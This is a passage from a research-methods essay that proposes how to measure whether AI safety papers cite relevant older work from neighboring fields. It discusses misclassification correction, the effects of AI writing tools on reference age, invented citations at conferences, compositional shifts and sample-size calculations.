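If $p$ is 5%, $s$ is 70% and $f$ is 3%, the measured share is 6.35%. That looks close to the truth, but almost half of the references in it are false. An analyst who labels a sample by hand can estimate $s$ and $f$ and then solve for the true share:

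$$p = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

The sample has to come from every period, because a program may make different mistakes with newer papers.

False labels do more damage when the measure is the share of papers with *at least one* reference to a neighboring field. If the program mislabels 1% of references, a paper with 30 references has a 26% chance of at least one false label, and a paper with 60 has a 45% chance. Interest in neighboring fields would then seem to grow just because bibliographies got longer. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026), a study of which language models scientists use, corrects for a similar problem, since a paper with more citation sentences is more likely to contain one that its program misreads. If a study of AI safety papers uses the at-least-one measure, people should check every reference that the program assigns to a neighboring field.

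Checking simple totals can reveal labeling problems. Sudharsan and colleagues report 50,050 in-text references to 19,051 distinct works. They classify 17,996 of those works as outside the discipline and report that these received 20,319 of the references. The 1,055 works within the discipline would then have received the other 29,731 references, or about 28 each. One of the totals is probably wrong or counts something different.

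### How AI writing tools could change references

Researchers who write with AI tools may find and cite different literature, but the evidence on whether they cite older or newer work is mixed. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) identified likely users from the wording of their abstracts. They then compared these users' references before and after adoption, using non-users as a comparison group. Adopters became 11.9% more likely to cite books, and their references became 0.38 years newer. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that the tools caused these changes, and their data end in June 2024, before most research assistants that search the web were available.

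*Citing Less Critically* tested the models alone. It removed citation sentences from 1,746 NLP papers and asked six language models to write replacements and suggest the same number of works. The models chose older works than the papers had cited, and the gap was widest, at 1.6 to 3.3 years, when the sentence criticized a work or contrasted it with the paper's own approach. All the papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so that data lacked the newest literature, but the pattern remained when the comparison covered only earlier works.

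The two results are compatible, because an author with a search tool can reject a model's suggestions and add recent papers. Together they mean that nobody can correct a trend in reference age by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years.

The models' citations also served different purposes. When a human author had contrasted a cited work with the new paper, the model's replacement did so only 35% to 51% of the time. An author who explains why an older method doesn't apply has engaged with it. If authors accept the models' text, their papers could cite as many older works as before but discuss fewer of them critically.

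#### Differences that existed before the tools

Chen and colleagues followed 71,133 authors from 2023 to September 2026. From each author's field, career stage and other characteristics, they predicted how many of the author's abstracts would show signs of AI assistance. They then compared authors whose abstracts showed fewer signs than predicted in both 2023–2024 and 2025–2026 with authors who matched or exceeded the prediction in both periods. The mean reference ages, in years, were:

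| Authors' abstracts | Before 2023 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer signs of AI use than predicted | 10.50 | 10.60 |
| As many signs as predicted, or more | 9.75 | 9.01 |

Authors with fewer signs of AI use already cited older work before the tools became common. They also drew on fewer subfields and more often returned to sources they had cited before. The gap in the share of reused references grew from 3.2 percentage points before 2023 to 8.0 points in 2025–2026.

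AI tools may have contributed to the wider gaps after 2023, but they can't explain the differences before that year. Chen and colleagues point out that uneven adoption can change the mix of references in AI-assisted papers even if no author changes how they cite. Their measure detects wording that resembles AI text, so it doesn't show who used a tool or for what. A study of AI safety papers should therefore compare each author's papers with that author's earlier ones, rather than compare AI-assisted papers with the rest.

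#### References to works that don't exist

Language models sometimes invent references. To estimate how often, Zhao and colleagues took the share of references they couldn't match to a real work and subtracted the same share from before these models existed. By August 2025, about 0.39% of references in new arXiv preprints were invented, spread thinly over many papers. Among preprints in social science and law on the server SSRN, the figure was 1.91%.

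Invented references have also reached leading conferences. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports them in at least 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, about 1% of those accepted. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports them in nearly 300 papers, including workshop papers, from three NLP conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

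According to ICLR, its 2026 conference used software to look for invented references by comparing those in each submission with several databases and a web search. The software raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people checked every flagged paper. The organizers rejected papers confirmed to contain invented references without further review and let authors appeal. They rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions for rule violations of all kinds, but don't give a separate figure for invented references.

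This check removes false references but doesn't detect relevant ones that authors have missed. It should also have little effect on a count of older research. At the arXiv rate, a paper with 50 references would contain 0.2 invented ones on average, whereas OpenAlex misses about six real ones. Invented references can only inflate a count, and an analyst can remove most of that inflation by confirming that each older work exists.

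### A rising average with no author changing

A change in who writes AI safety papers could cause a larger error than invented references. In the 2026 conference classification, 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 (56%) were connected to a listed safety organization or funder, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026.

Suppose that papers with such a connection give 5% of their references to older work from neighboring fields, and all other papers give 10%. These rates are invented and stay the same in both years. The averages are

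$$\tfrac{5}{9}(5\%) + \tfrac{4}{9}(10\%) = 7.2\% \quad\text{in 2019}$$

$$\tfrac{150}{954}(5\%) + \tfrac{804}{954}(10\%) = 9.2\% \quad\text{in 2026}$$

The average rises by two percentage points, or more than a quarter, although neither group's own average has changed. If the connected papers cited more older work than the others, the same shift would lower the overall average. The 2019 figure is also fragile, since it would be 7.8% with one fewer connected paper.

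An analyst can separate the two kinds of change. Let $w$ be the share of connected papers, $r_c$ their average rate and $r_o$ the rate of the others. With a bar for the average of the two years and $\Delta$ for the change between them,

$$\Delta\text{average} = \underbrace{\bar{w}\,\Delta r_c + (1-\bar{w})\,\Delta r_o}_{\text{changed habits}} + \underbrace{(\bar{r}_c - \bar{r}_o)\,\Delta w}_{\text{changed mix}}$$

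Suppose the connected papers had moved from 5% to 7% while the others stayed at 10%. The average would have risen by 2.3 points, with 0.7 points coming from changes in citation habits and 1.6 from changes in the mix of papers.

This calculation still treats each group as uniform. A comparison of returning authors only would show whether individuals changed.

### A study that could measure the change

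A feasible study would test whether more AI safety papers now cite relevant older work from neighboring fields than in 2019–2022, and whether the increase is larger than any in comparable machine learning papers. Researchers would then read the papers to find out whether the authors used that work.

#### Papers and controls

The conference classification provides a starting set of safety papers. Researchers would add preprints and workshop papers, applying the same definition of AI safety to every year, and keep forum posts separate. They could compare 2019–2022 with 2025–2026, omitting 2023–2024 so that the two periods differ clearly.

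Each safety paper would need a control paper from elsewhere in machine learning, published in the same year and type of venue, with a bibliography of similar length and a topic growing about as fast. Where possible, the two papers should also have the same number of new authors. The control for a safety paper on reward models might be a paper on training language models to write code. If citations of older work rise by the same amount in both groups, the cause is probably something that affects machine learning generally, such as better search tools.

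The study would count a reference as old if the work appeared at least ten years before the citing paper, because a fixed cutoff year would make later papers seem to cite less old work every year. The ten-year window makes newer works eligible each year, so researchers should repeat the comparison using only works from 2009 or earlier.

#### A list of relevant works

Before anyone looks at the bibliographies, at least two specialists from each relevant field would list older works for each topic and state what a safety paper could gain from them. For reward design, an economist might list Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 article and explain that it predicts when a stronger reward for one task will harm another. For changes between training and use, a statistician might list the correction for covariate shift.

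Fixing the list in advance keeps critics from searching each paper for omissions. But specialists may overrate their own field, so an AI safety researcher should be able to challenge any entry, and a work should stay only if the specialists can defend its relevance. The team should publish the final list before collecting references, as Navaie did with a plan for coding alignment papers. The team should also list textbooks and surveys that explain the same results, and count citations to them in a second measure.

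The list can't include every useful work, so specialists should also read a random sample of papers that cite nothing on it. They could find unlisted works and old ideas under new names, and estimate how many papers the main count misses.

#### Coding engagement

Two people would independently read every passage that cites a listed work and choose one of three labels:

- the paper only mentions the work
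- the paper explains how the work applies, or why it doesn't
- the paper uses its result, method or argument

They shouldn't see authors' names or publication dates, although the other references will often reveal the approximate year.

Existing studies suggest that people can agree on broad labels. In *MUSES* (2026), a study of which references shape a researcher's next paper, two coders labeled 300 passages. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78 for three broad categories and 0.72 for more detailed ones. Sudharsan and colleagues report 0.60 on a related measure for seven purposes of citation, but 0.84 for a five-point rating of depth.

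Raw agreement would be misleading here because engagement is rare. Kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the share of passages on which the coders agree and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose there are two labels, and each coder marks 5% of passages as engagement. If they agree on 90% of passages, they have never marked the same passage as engagement. Chance agreement is $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$, so kappa is slightly below zero. The coders should train on a sample with extra cases of engagement, then measure agreement on an ordinary sample before starting the main work.

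Software can help find passages, but people should make the final decision. The classifier in *MUSES* found 93% of the references that had shaped the citing research, but only 63% of the ones it selected were correct. That would be good enough for a first pass.

#### How many papers the study needs

The main measure is the share of papers that cite at least one listed work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, the number of papers needed in each period is about

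$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

For a rise from 30% to 40%, this gives

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.21 + 0.24)}{0.01} \approx 353$$

Adding controls increases the number, because their shares also vary by chance. The table is based on the assumption that the controls stay at 30%, and it doesn't include any gain in precision from matching.

| Rise among safety papers | Papers per period, no controls | Papers per period and group, with controls |
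|---|---|---|
| 30% to 35% | 1,372 | 2,689 |
| 30% to 40% | 353 | 682 |
| 30% to 45% | 159 | 306 |
| 30% to 50% | 90 | 172 |

The conference corpus has only 114 safety papers from 2019 to 2022, so the early share would remain very uncertain no matter how many recent papers were added. With 1,000 papers from the later period and no controls, the study would have about a 59% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40%. An unlimited number would raise that chance to only 64%.

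Preprints could fill the gap. Kirchner and colleagues had gathered 707 alignment preprints by 2022, slightly more than the 682 that the design with controls requires. But some predate 2019 or also appeared at the conferences, and others may not fit the definition, so the study would need more.

The study would also need extra papers because the same people write many of them. If each set of authors contributed three papers and the correlation between their papers were 0.2, the number required in each of the study's four groups would rise by 40%, from 682 to about 955, for a total of 3,820. Software could match the papers' bibliographies to the list, and coders would have to read about a third of the papers if the assumed shares are right. At two passages per paper and 15 minutes per passage, each coder would spend about 620 hours, or 16 full working weeks.

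The 30% starting share is a guess, so the team should first run a pilot with perhaps 100 early papers. A lower share would change the number of papers needed. For example, detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 431 papers per period without controls. The pilot would also show whether the specialists can agree on a list, which may be harder than counting citations to it.
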